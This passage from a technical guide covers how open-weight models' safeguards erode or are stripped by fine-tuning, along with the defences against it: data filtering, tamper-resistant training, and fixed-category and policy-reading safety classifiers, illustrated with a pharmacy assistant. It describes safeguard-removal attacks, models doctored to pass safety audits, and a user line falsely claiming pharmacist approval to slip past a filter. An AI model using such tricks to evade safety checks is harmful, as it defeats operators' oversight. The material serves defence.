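The rate never came near the original 5.5%, and adding examples beyond the first few hundred made little difference. Qi and colleagues did not measure how much the added examples reduced usefulness.

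Guo and colleagues got a far better result by adding the safety examples after the other training. Ten were enough to bring unsafe answers down to 0% in models trained on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough in models trained on 5,000. In the other study, extra safety training beforehand gave much less protection. A version of Llama that had received 256 additional safety examples went from 0% unsafe answers to 85.7% after full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. The two studies used different models, so they don't prove that the order makes the difference, but a short round of safety training at the end takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

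The repair changed scores on three general tests by less than 4 points in either direction, except that one version lost 10.6 points on a reading test. None of those tests measures whether the repaired model also refuses harmless questions. The pharmacy company could easily, if accidentally, teach its assistant to reject every question about overdoses, including the worried parent's. To avoid this, it would need to include training examples in which the right response is to state the maximum dose and provide an emergency number.

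The finished model needs its own safety test, whatever the builder does. Cao and colleagues repeated each run three times with different random starting conditions, and harmful compliance varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some of the three runs crossed their 10-point threshold and others did not. A good result for one run therefore doesn't show that the next will be safe, even with the same data and settings. The builder should also run the test after any later merging or compression.

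Such tests require few resources. Cao and colleagues used 288 harmful requests per model and had two language models judge the answers. For the LoRA versions, the judges' verdicts on whether an answer complied matched in 98.7% of cases. But results from a standard set of requests about malware and fraud are weak evidence of how a model handles questions about medicines, so the pharmacy company would also have to write its own questions, including harmless ones. An audit is also less reliable for a derivative that someone else made, because Qi and colleagues showed that a person can tamper with a model so that it passes a safety test but still complies with harmful requests under other conditions.

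### When people remove safeguards on purpose

These remedies work only for builders who want to keep the safeguards. Other people deliberately remove them, and the modified models circulate openly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been further trained specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Once someone publishes a modified model, others need no skill to use it.

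Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The original developers can at best make this slow and expensive. They try to do so by leaving dangerous material out of pretraining and by training the model to resist later changes.

### Filtering the pretraining data

A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge it refuses to share. Filtering the training data aims to prevent the model from acquiring that knowledge in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on biology related to bioweapons, using a public set of harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

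Their pipeline sorts documents in two stages. The first checks each document against a list of keywords, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. Documents with fewer than two of the listed terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, pass without further checks. A small text classifier then scores the rest, and the pipeline discards those above a set threshold. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the language model itself, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics cards.

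The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that matched the keywords, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. This is thorough, but it also removes a lot of harmless biology.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering the training data. The filtered models scored as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder form of the biology test, in which a model rates each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

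The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't weaken the protection either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful topics after pretraining. Filtering thus protects against accidental erosion as well as deliberate attack, but only for the topics it covers.

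Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later disputed how much of this resistance comes from the filtering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they re-examined the same models and found that the filtered version's advantage could disappear or even reverse. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance, and they prove that the absence of information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning. Their experiments on these models lasted only 293 training steps, with three repeats, so they don't show what would happen over 10,000 steps. Even so, the results show that developers can't assume a filtered model is hard to retrain without testing it against a wider range of attacks.

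Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one with a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well, so retrieval can restore much of what filtering removed. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone. But no combination held up against further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help. Casper and colleagues note that experts search better than novices, and that nobody had yet tested whether large models that know a field also search better than those that don't.

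Bengio and colleagues judge filtering more promising for preventing complex tasks such as weapon development than simple behaviour such as writing offensive text, which a model can produce from ordinary language. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering had no effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss, so how the filtering is done matters. They also question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security, since both need the same knowledge. The pharmacy company faces the same problem with overdoses, because its assistant must know which doses are dangerous in order to warn people.

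*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies removing individual tokens instead of whole documents from training data, accepts that such dual-use knowledge is hard to filter. It still favours filtering as the safer option because no safeguard applied after pretraining is robust. The paper suggests that companies with closed models could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. An original developer who publishes weights cannot restrict the complete version to trusted users, because anyone who has it can pass it on.

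Some developers already filter the training data of biology models. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out many viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), no one had yet tested how well such models resist further training. The paper also cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on text models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. That is encouraging, but the largest open-weight models are about a thousand times bigger.

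In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) not only filter the pretraining data but also regularly adjust the weights during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They tested this on a model with 1 billion parameters, with medicine as the unwanted subject. To predict medical abstracts as well as an unfiltered model, their model needed more than 20 times as much further training as a model trained on filtered data alone. The suppression also affected how well the model predicted the text it was meant to learn, though this trade-off improved with model size.

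### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training works on a model that may already have the dangerous knowledge. The original developer simulates an attack during safety training and adjusts the weights so that the attack fails. In a simple version, the loss is

L(θ) = L_useful(θ) + λ L_safe(A(θ)),

where A(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack. The first term keeps the model good at ordinary tasks. The second is low if the model still behaves safely after the attack, and λ sets how much that counts. Training of this kind costs far more than ordinary safety training, because the developer has to run many small attacks along the way.

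Defences meant to keep a model safe through further training perform much worse in outside tests than in their inventors' own. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps, and many fail within dozens. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a related group of methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model.

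Much of the gap probably arises because developers train the model against only a few kinds of simulated attack, while an outsider can use a different kind or different settings. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR, a prominent method, out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it failed against attacks unlike those used in training and damaged the model's knowledge and fluency.

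Making a model's safeguards take many more training steps to remove might still not stop a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The long attacks on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle than the computing, but it is unclear by how much.

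### What original developers report

Developers who want a model with durable safeguards will find little information to help them choose. Casper and colleagues selected the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released a general text model in 2025, and read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most popular model family. The families were Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE Deep, LLaDA and GLM-4.5.

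Six of the ten reports mention choosing or filtering training data for safety. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 do so in one to three sentences, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4 in a paragraph, and Granite 3.3 in a section of its own. Some of these passages are about the examples used in later safety training, which don't provide the kind of protection O'Brien and colleagues measured. Only gpt-oss comes with tests of what happens when somebody tampers with the model, which OpenAI described in a separate paper. No report mentions tamper-resistant training.

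A missing mention doesn't prove that a developer did nothing. Companies may filter data without saying so, perhaps to avoid revealing what they removed, and several of the ten publish separate safety classifiers that the survey did not count. Casper and colleagues also recorded only how much each document reported and did not judge whether the methods worked. For nine of the ten model families, a downstream developer would find no measure in the documents of how well the safeguards survive deliberate tampering.

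It is unclear whether releases in 2026 report more, because the survey covers models that were popular on 15 October 2025. Developers may be paying more attention, however. Z.AI, whose GLM-4.5 report mentioned none of these safeguards, has since written recommendations with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the accidental loss of safety during ordinary fine-tuning as a risk that developers should manage. But it contains no test results for particular models, so builders still have to look for those in each model's documents or run the tests themselves.

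## Safety classifiers with fixed categories

A developer who can't rely on a model's own refusals can add a safety classifier to check each request and answer. These classifiers are usually small language models fine-tuned to label text, and retraining the assistant does not affect them. The main open classifier families come with a built-in list of harm categories, so the pharmacy company could download one and have a working filter the same afternoon. Casper and colleagues say such tools are very valuable to release alongside open weights, but that anyone who has the model can trivially disable them.

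### From a message to a decision

Suppose a customer asks how many paracetamol tablets are safe in one day. With Meta's Llama Guard 4, the check has four steps:

1. The builder's software copies the message into a template. The layout in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* contains an instruction to look for unsafe content, the list of categories, the conversation and the required form of the reply.
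2. The classifier predicts the next token, and its training has made "safe" and "unsafe" by far the likeliest. After "unsafe" it adds category codes, such as S11 for suicide and self-harm.
3. The software takes the label as it stands, or turns the probabilities into a score and compares the score with a threshold.
4. The software acts on the result. It may pass the message to the assistant, block it, show a fixed reply or alert a pharmacist.

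A common way to compute the score is

s = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe),

where z_unsafe and z_safe are the raw numbers the model computes for the two words, and σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The software flags the message if s reaches the threshold. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes a similar score, based on the probability of the first token. According to Google's *Model Page* for ShieldGemma, that classifier works in the same way, with "Yes" and "No" as the two words.

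To check an answer, the software also sends the classifier the customer's question, because an answer like "eight" means little without it. Most classifiers need the complete answer, but Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a second version of its classifier that labels each token as the assistant produces it, so the software can stop a bad answer before it is finished.

### What the main families offer

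| Classifier | Billions of weights | Built-in categories | Languages | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 | 14 | English and seven others | Llama 4 Community License |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2, 9 or 27 | 4 | English | Google's Gemma terms |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 (IBM) | 8 | 13, of which 9 concern harm | English | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 0.6, 4 or 8 | 9 | 119 languages and dialects | Apache 2.0 |
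| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (NVIDIA) | 8 | 23 | 9 | NVIDIA Open Model License and Llama 3.1 licence |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (NVIDIA) | 4 | The list from NVIDIA's Aegis 2 dataset | 12 | OpenMDW-1.1 and Gemma terms |

Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 also accept images. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* is a separate image classifier with 4 billion weights. Granite Guardian's four other categories concern errors, not harm. According to IBM, three cover answers based on retrieved documents, and one covers faulty calls to outside software.

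The categories differ in wording as well as number. ShieldGemma has a single category for dangerous content, which covers firearms, terrorism and instructions for suicide. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* divides these topics among categories for violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and also has categories for defamation, elections and specialised advice. Qwen3Guard has a category for false claims about governments and public figures.

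The threshold is the easiest setting for developers to change. *Granite Guardian* (2024) recommends choosing one to suit the product. Qwen3Guard offers a coarser control through a third label, "controversial", which is treated as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. To create the label, Alibaba's team trained a permissive and a severe version of the classifier on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, then applied the label to texts on which the two versions disagreed.

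Developers can also edit the category list, since it is ordinary text in the template. But a classifier is trained on many examples of its maker's categories, and for a new category it has only the description. *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, lists Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as not supporting custom categories, although Meta's instructions for Llama Guard invite developers to rewrite its categories. Google warns that ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to how developers word a rule. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* advises testing any custom criterion before using it in a product. By contrast, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) explicitly allows categories not in the training data, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) has a separate mode for a full written policy.

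Fine-tuning changes the classifier itself. NVIDIA made its 8-billion-parameter classifier by training a rank-8 LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1, a method a small company could copy. Getting the training examples is harder. *TRACE* lists about 515,000 for NVIDIA's classifier and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard, though only about 14,000 for the first Llama Guard.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and a single accuracy figure hides which one it makes. Let TP be the number of harmful messages it flags, FN the harmful ones it misses, FP the harmless ones it flags and TN the harmless ones it lets through. The usual measures are:

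- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless messages that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged messages that really are harmful.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall both are.

Suppose the pharmacy assistant receives 100,000 messages and 1% of them are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 31% of the 2,880 flagged messages are harmful. If the software blocks every flagged message, it blocks about two harmless messages for each harmful one.

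The F1 score here is 46%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same classifier would score 94%, because there would be far fewer harmless messages to flag by mistake. Many published tests contain a much higher proportion of harmful text than a pharmacy would receive, so a high F1 score on those tests doesn't mean that most of the pharmacy's alarms will be right.

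Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, sometimes sharply, as Qwen3Guard's two modes show. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on texts of about 256 words from 17 existing benchmarks. Strict mode caught 87.9% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged about 15% of the safe ones. Loose mode caught 56.5% and wrongly flagged about 4%. At those rates, the pharmacy would get about 15,100 false alarms in strict mode and miss 121 of the 1,000 harmful messages. In loose mode, it would get about 3,600 false alarms and miss 435 harmful messages.

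The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since benchmarks include many harmless texts that look suspicious. The false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless texts are used. NVIDIA ran Nemotron 3.5 on three sets of ordinary questions about images and documents, all of which it assumed to be safe, and the rate ranged from 0.1% to 6%. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* gives false positive rates of 10% and 44% for one policy-reading model on two public test sets.

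The pharmacy company therefore needs to measure the rate on its own customers' messages. A random sample of 1,000 would give a fair estimate of the false positive rate, but it would contain only about ten harmful messages. That is too few to estimate recall, so the company would have to collect or write harmful examples separately.

### What the benchmarks measure

A classifier scores lower on a benchmark whose labels follow different rules from its own, even when it works as intended. On Aegis, a benchmark with strict labels, Qwen3Guard 8B has an F1 score of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. Loose mode scores higher on OpenAI's moderation set, which has more permissive labels, with 81.3% compared to 68.8% in strict mode.

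The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the model an average score of 90.0% on seven sets of English requests, higher than every rival. But this average uses the better-scoring mode for each set, which a developer cannot identify without labelled messages. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% for PolyGuard, a university-built classifier. Llama Guard 4 scored 75.9% and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma 70.4%. Meta does not publish comparisons with competitors because, it says, they follow different policies.

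Two larger comparisons from 2026 come from outside these companies. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 classifiers on six existing multilingual benchmarks and on a new one in 13 language settings. Chen, Wu and Hu tested how well classifiers find a harmful passage in a longer text.

| Classifier | Average F1, six multilingual benchmarks (Zhao and colleagues) | F1, disguised breaches of local rules (Zhao and colleagues) | Recall at 256 words (Chen and colleagues) | Recall at 32,768 words (Chen and colleagues) |
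|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 60% | 6% | 66.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55% | 27% | 55.5% | 7.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Not tested | Not tested | 41.5% | 0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 8B | 76% | 25% | 78.1% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 69% | 8% | 87.9% (strict) | 33.5% (strict) |

Neither comparison includes Granite Guardian or Nemotron 3.5.

For the new benchmark, Zhao and colleagues used a language model to extract safety rules from 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines. They then generated requests that break the rules but read like professional or bureaucratic enquiries. The fixed-category classifiers mostly failed to flag these requests. A policy-reading model that received the relevant rule with each request scored 84%. The fixed-category classifiers did not receive the rules, some of which concern how organisations develop and use AI, a subject outside their categories.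 Their low scores therefore reflect the gap between built-in categories and local law more than how well the classifiers do what they were trained to do. Zhao and colleagues also trained a competing classifier on data from the same benchmark, and it ranked first.

The small Llama Guard 3 1B shows that F1 alone can mislead. Its F1 score on the disguised requests was 47%, the highest in the table. But it flagged 47% of the requests that broke a rule and 45% of those that didn't, so its flags were almost useless for telling the two apart.

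### Other languages

Classifiers usually do best in English. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 4 has 69% recall in English and an average of 43% across seven other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests classifiers with African languages, also found the highest scores in English and warns that these scores don't carry over to languages with little training data.

Training on more languages can reduce classifiers' weakness outside English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic requests, NVIDIA's previous classifier had an F1 of 95.4% in English and 21.1% in Arabic, according to Alibaba's report. Its successor, trained on nine languages including Arabic, scored 97% on RTP-LX in tests by Zhao and colleagues, though they may not have used the same mix of languages as Alibaba. Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode averaged 83.9% across the 30 less common languages in that set, compared with 42.7%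 for Llama Guard 4. A pharmacy with customers who write in Polish or Welsh may rule out more classifiers by checking which languages they support than by comparing their English scores.

### Long texts and conversations

Chen and colleagues hid short safe and unsafe samples among harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 classifier settings, recall on unsafe samples fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Llama Guard 4's recall had already dropped from 55.5% to 25.1% when the text reached about 1,000 words.

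Length alone explains only part of the fall in recall. Average recall dropped from 76.0% to 25.1% when the researchers padded the unsafe sample with harmless text, but only from 85.4% to 67.5% when they padded it with copies of itself. In six of the classifiers, the share of attention going to the unsafe passage shrank by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew. The gap between z_unsafe and z_safe also narrowed, so more unsafe texts fell below the threshold. NVIDIA's classifier accepts only about 8,000 tokens, which may explain some of its lost recall on the longest texts, but its recall had already more than halved at 4,096 words.

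The pharmacy company could run into this problem even without an attacker. Its software adds leaflet passages to each customer's question, so if a builder sends the whole prompt to the classifier, one worrying sentence may be lost in a page of dosage tables. The builder can avoid this by sending only the conversation. If the conversation is long, the software can split it into pieces and check each one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this improved the average score of six classifiers by 22% when the piece size was chosen to suit the length of the text. However, it takes more computing, and checking more pieces creates more chances of a false alarm.

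Some classifiers are much better than others at detecting harm in ordinary conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested two on conversations written by people, measuring the probability that each gave a harmful conversation a higher score than a harmless one. This was 0.695 for Llama Guard 3 1B and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Where built-in categories misfit a pharmacy

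*ExpGuard* (2026), which introduces a classifier for finance, healthcare and law, reports that general-purpose classifiers also often struggle with technical terms and subtle risks in those fields. The pharmacy has a more basic problem with the categories themselves.

Llama Guard 4 counts an answer as unsafe if it contains specialised medical advice, which is much of what the pharmacy assistant is meant to give. The company could delete that category, but it also covers answers that wrongly present something dangerous as safe, such as a harmful combination of drugs. To keep only that part, the company would have to rewrite the description and test whether the classifier follows the new wording. NVIDIA's list includes "Controlled/Regulated Substances", "Unauthorized Advice" and "Needs Caution". A question about codeine could plausibly fall under all three, and the standard template gives these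 names without defining them.

Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma have no category for medical advice, so they should flag fewer ordinary medical answers than classifiers that have one. But they do cover instructions for suicide, so they could still flag an answer that states the highest safe dose of paracetamol, because it also tells the reader roughly what dose becomes dangerous.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two small classifiers as filters on medical requests. Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B each blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, and ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. At those rates, Llama Guard would raise about 6,300 false alarms on the pharmacy's 100,000 messages, with precision of roughly 13%, and ShieldGemma would raise about 1,300, with precision of roughly 43%. Llama Guard 3 1B did much worse on Zhao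 and colleagues' requests, which is a reason not to rely on either study's results for a new product. Customers' hurried questions may differ from both sets of requests.

Some errors would remain even with a perfect threshold. A worried parent and a person thinking of suicide can type the same sentence, and identical text gets an identical score. A classifier that sees earlier messages might distinguish the two, unless the conversation is so long that it dilutes the evidence. Blocking would be a poor response to either person, since the parent needs the dosage information and the person thinking of suicide needs immediate help.

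Another danger for the pharmacy is a wrong dose in an otherwise inoffensive answer, and most of these lists have no category for it. Granite Guardian's groundedness check comes closest. It looks for claims that the supplied documents don't support, so it could catch a dose that isn't in the leaflet, but it would miss a wrong dose taken from an outdated leaflet. IBM has trained and tested the model only in English.

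*ECHO* (2026) describes a health assistant that solves the problem by sorting requests into nine categories of its own, including separate ones for medication questions, mild emotional stress, acute medical risk and self-harm. Before the classifier runs, a simpler rule looks for the name of a medicine close to a word about self-harm, so that the medicine's name alone does not trigger it. The classifier was trained on about 2,000 examples, with especially heavy penalties for missed dangers.

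Even those categories would not suit every health product. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) sets out rules for mental-health chatbots under which a reply may name a medicine and explain it, but must never give a dose. The pharmacy assistant has to give doses, so a single built-in category for medication advice would be wrong for one of the two products. A developer can write down the difference in one sentence, and policy-reading safety models accept that kind of instruction.

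## Safety models that apply a developer's own written policy

A policy-reading safety model receives the developer's written rules and each message, then labels the message according to those rules. Developers can change what counts as a violation by editing the rules, without retraining the model. A pharmacy company and the maker of a mental-health chatbot could run the same downloaded model with different rules.

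The most prominent open model of this kind is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released as a research preview on 29 October 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It comes in two sizes, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which OpenAI made by further training its general open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger one has 117 billion weights and fits on a single H100 data-centre graphics card. The smaller one has 21 billion weights, more than twice as many as the pharmacy assistant it would be checking, but uses only 3.6 billion of them to compute each token.

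### From a policy to a label

To build a conventional classifier, people label thousands of examples according to a policy and train the classifier on them. OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that the classifier never receives the policy. It learns the boundary between safe and unsafe from similarities among the examples, so changing the boundary requires new labels and retraining. Llama Guard's category list is only a partial exception, because the model was trained on the same categories.

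With gpt-oss-safeguard, the policy is part of the input:

1. The developer's software puts the policy in the system message and the content to check in the user message. The content can be a request, an answer or a whole conversation.
2. The model generates a chain of thought, which is working text that compares the content with the policy's definitions and rules.
3. It then generates the result in whatever form the policy asks for, such as a single digit, the code of the broken rule, or a label with a short explanation.
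4. The software acts on the result, as it would with any other classifier.

Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, which affects how long the chain of thought is. They also have to use OpenAI's harmony prompt format, because the model does not work correctly without it.

OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. The company trained the model on labelling tasks using reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its labels matched the judgments of human experts. This teaches the model to apply written rules in general, so it should also be able to apply rules that were not in the training data.

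### A policy for the pharmacy assistant

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The examples should include borderline cases of both allowed and forbidden content. The guide also advises developers to avoid words like "usually", state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, send unclear cases to a person and repeat the required output format near the end.

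A policy for checking the pharmacy's customer messages could look like this:

> **Instructions.** Label the customer's latest message, using earlier messages as context. Return only one label (ALLOW, BLOCK, URGENT or REVIEW), the code of the rule that applies and a one-sentence reason. If several rules apply, URGENT overrides BLOCK, BLOCK overrides REVIEW, and REVIEW overrides ALLOW.
>
> **Definitions**
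> - Dose question: asks how much of a medicine a person can take, or how much is dangerous.
> - Overdose: someone has already taken more than the leaflet allows. For an adult taking 500 mg paracetamol tablets, this means more than 8 in 24 hours. Assume 500 mg if the customer gives no strength.
> - Self-harm: a stated or clearly implied wish to die or to injure oneself.
>
> **Allowed**
> - A1: a dose question with no sign of self-harm or overdose.
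> - A2: a question about side effects, interactions, storage or missed doses.
>
> **Forbidden**
> - B1: a request for help with poisoning or secretly sedating someone.
> - B2: a request for a way to get a prescription medicine without a prescription.
>
> **Urgent**
> - U1: any sign of self-harm.
> - U2: an overdose, accidental or deliberate.
>
> **Borderline cases**
> - A dose question that gives no reason for asking falls under A1.
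> - R1: a question about hiding medicine in food needs REVIEW, because carers sometimes do this on medical advice.
> - R2: a message that shows distress but no sign of self-harm needs REVIEW.
>
> **Examples**
> - "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" ALLOW, A1
> - "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" ALLOW, A2
> - "What can I slip into his drink so he passes out?" BLOCK, B1
> - "Mum won't swallow her tablets. Can I crush them into her yoghurt?" REVIEW, R1
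> - "My toddler just drank half a bottle of paracetamol syrup." URGENT, U2

Suppose a customer writes, "My daughter is four and has a fever. How much paracetamol would be dangerous for her?" The correct result is ALLOW under A1, because the definition of a dose question includes dangerous amounts, nobody has taken too much, and there is no sign of self-harm. A classifier with a built-in category for medical advice or suicide might have flagged this message.

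Another customer writes, "My tooth is killing me and I've had ten paracetamol since this morning. Can I take two more before bed?" This is also a dose question, and "killing me" is only a figure of speech. But ten tablets exceeds the limit of eight in the definition, so U2 applies and A1, which excludes overdoses, does not. The correct result is URGENT, and the software could then show an emergency number and alert a pharmacist. If the policy didn't state the limit, the result would depend on whether the safety model had learned it in training.

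A company can't use a written policy to tell the worried parent from the suicidal person if both type only "How much paracetamol is dangerous?", but it can use the policy to choose what happens to that message. The rules above let the message through, and the company can use the assistant's system prompt to require an emergency number in the answer. If the company changed the first borderline case to REVIEW, every such question would go to a pharmacist.

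OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. It introduced six ready-made policies for products that teenagers use, covering topics such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods. Developers can edit these policies and use them with gpt-oss-safeguard or other reasoning models. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have released a successor to gpt-oss-safeguard.

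### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with the general models they are based on, with Safety Reasoner and with gpt-5-thinking, a larger reasoning model. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to label content under all of them. The other two tests use public data: a moderation set OpenAI published in 2022, and ToxicChat, a set of messages people sent to an open-source chatbot.

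| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The multi-policy figures are low because an item counts as correct only if the labels under all the policies are right. A model that gets nine out of ten labels right gets no credit for that item. If a model has probability p of being right under each policy, and its errors are independent, its score with k policies is

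accuracy = p^k.

OpenAI does not state how many policies it used. A score of 46.3% would correspond to 92.6% accuracy on each policy if there were ten policies, or 85.7% if there were five. The accuracy on each policy would be lower if the errors tend to fall on the same difficult items.

The extra training helped, since both safeguard models scored 11 to 14 points higher than the models they came from. The larger model beat gpt-5-thinking by only 3.1 points and the smaller one by 0.4, and OpenAI gives no margin of error. Outsiders can't check how closely the policies in this internal test resemble those used in training.

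The differences are smaller on the public datasets. Qwen3Guard 8B, which uses fixed categories, scored 81.3% on OpenAI's moderation set in loose mode, less than 2 points below gpt-oss-safeguard. So a written policy may add little accuracy for familiar kinds of harm. It should matter more when the rules are unusual, because built-in categories don't cover them.

### Limits that OpenAI reports

OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI suggests training one when a complex risk justifies the work. The pharmacy company has no such examples at launch, so starting with a written policy is more practical.

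Generating a chain of thought for every message also takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has accounted for as much as 16% of total computing power. The company therefore uses smaller classifiers first to select what Safety Reasoner will check, and runs some checks after the user has received an answer.

The explanations can be wrong too. OpenAI did not train the chain of thought directly and warns that it may contain invented content, including statements that don't match the policy. A pharmacist who reviews a flagged message should compare the explanation with the actual rule. Requiring the model to cite a rule code makes this easier, and software can reject a code that isn't in the policy. OpenAI advises against showing the raw chain of thought to ordinary users.

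The safeguard models are also weak at handling conflicting instructions. OpenAI ran six tests in which a user message tried to get the model to break a rule set in a system or developer message. The larger safeguard model did worse than gpt-oss-120b on four tests, and the smaller one did worse than gpt-oss-20b on all six. In one test, a developer message forbade a certain phrase and the user tried to trick the model into producing it. The larger safeguard model withheld the phrase 78.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for gpt-oss-120b. The smaller one withheld it 43.9% of the time, compared with 66.1% for gpt-oss-20b.

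OpenAI considers these results less important because it does not recommend the safeguard models for chatting with users. But the content to be checked goes in the user message, and the person who wrote it may be trying to get it past the filter. For example, a customer could add a line claiming that a pharmacist has already approved the question. Since OpenAI measured chat behaviour and not labelling, the pharmacy company would have to test such messages itself to find out how often they get past the filter.

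### Other models that take a policy

Several other developers have trained smaller models to apply rules they are given. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, a rank-16 LoRA adaptation of Llama 3.1 8B. Its training set has more than 384,000 policy instructions with varying categories, which makes it harder for the model to succeed by memorising a single list of categories.

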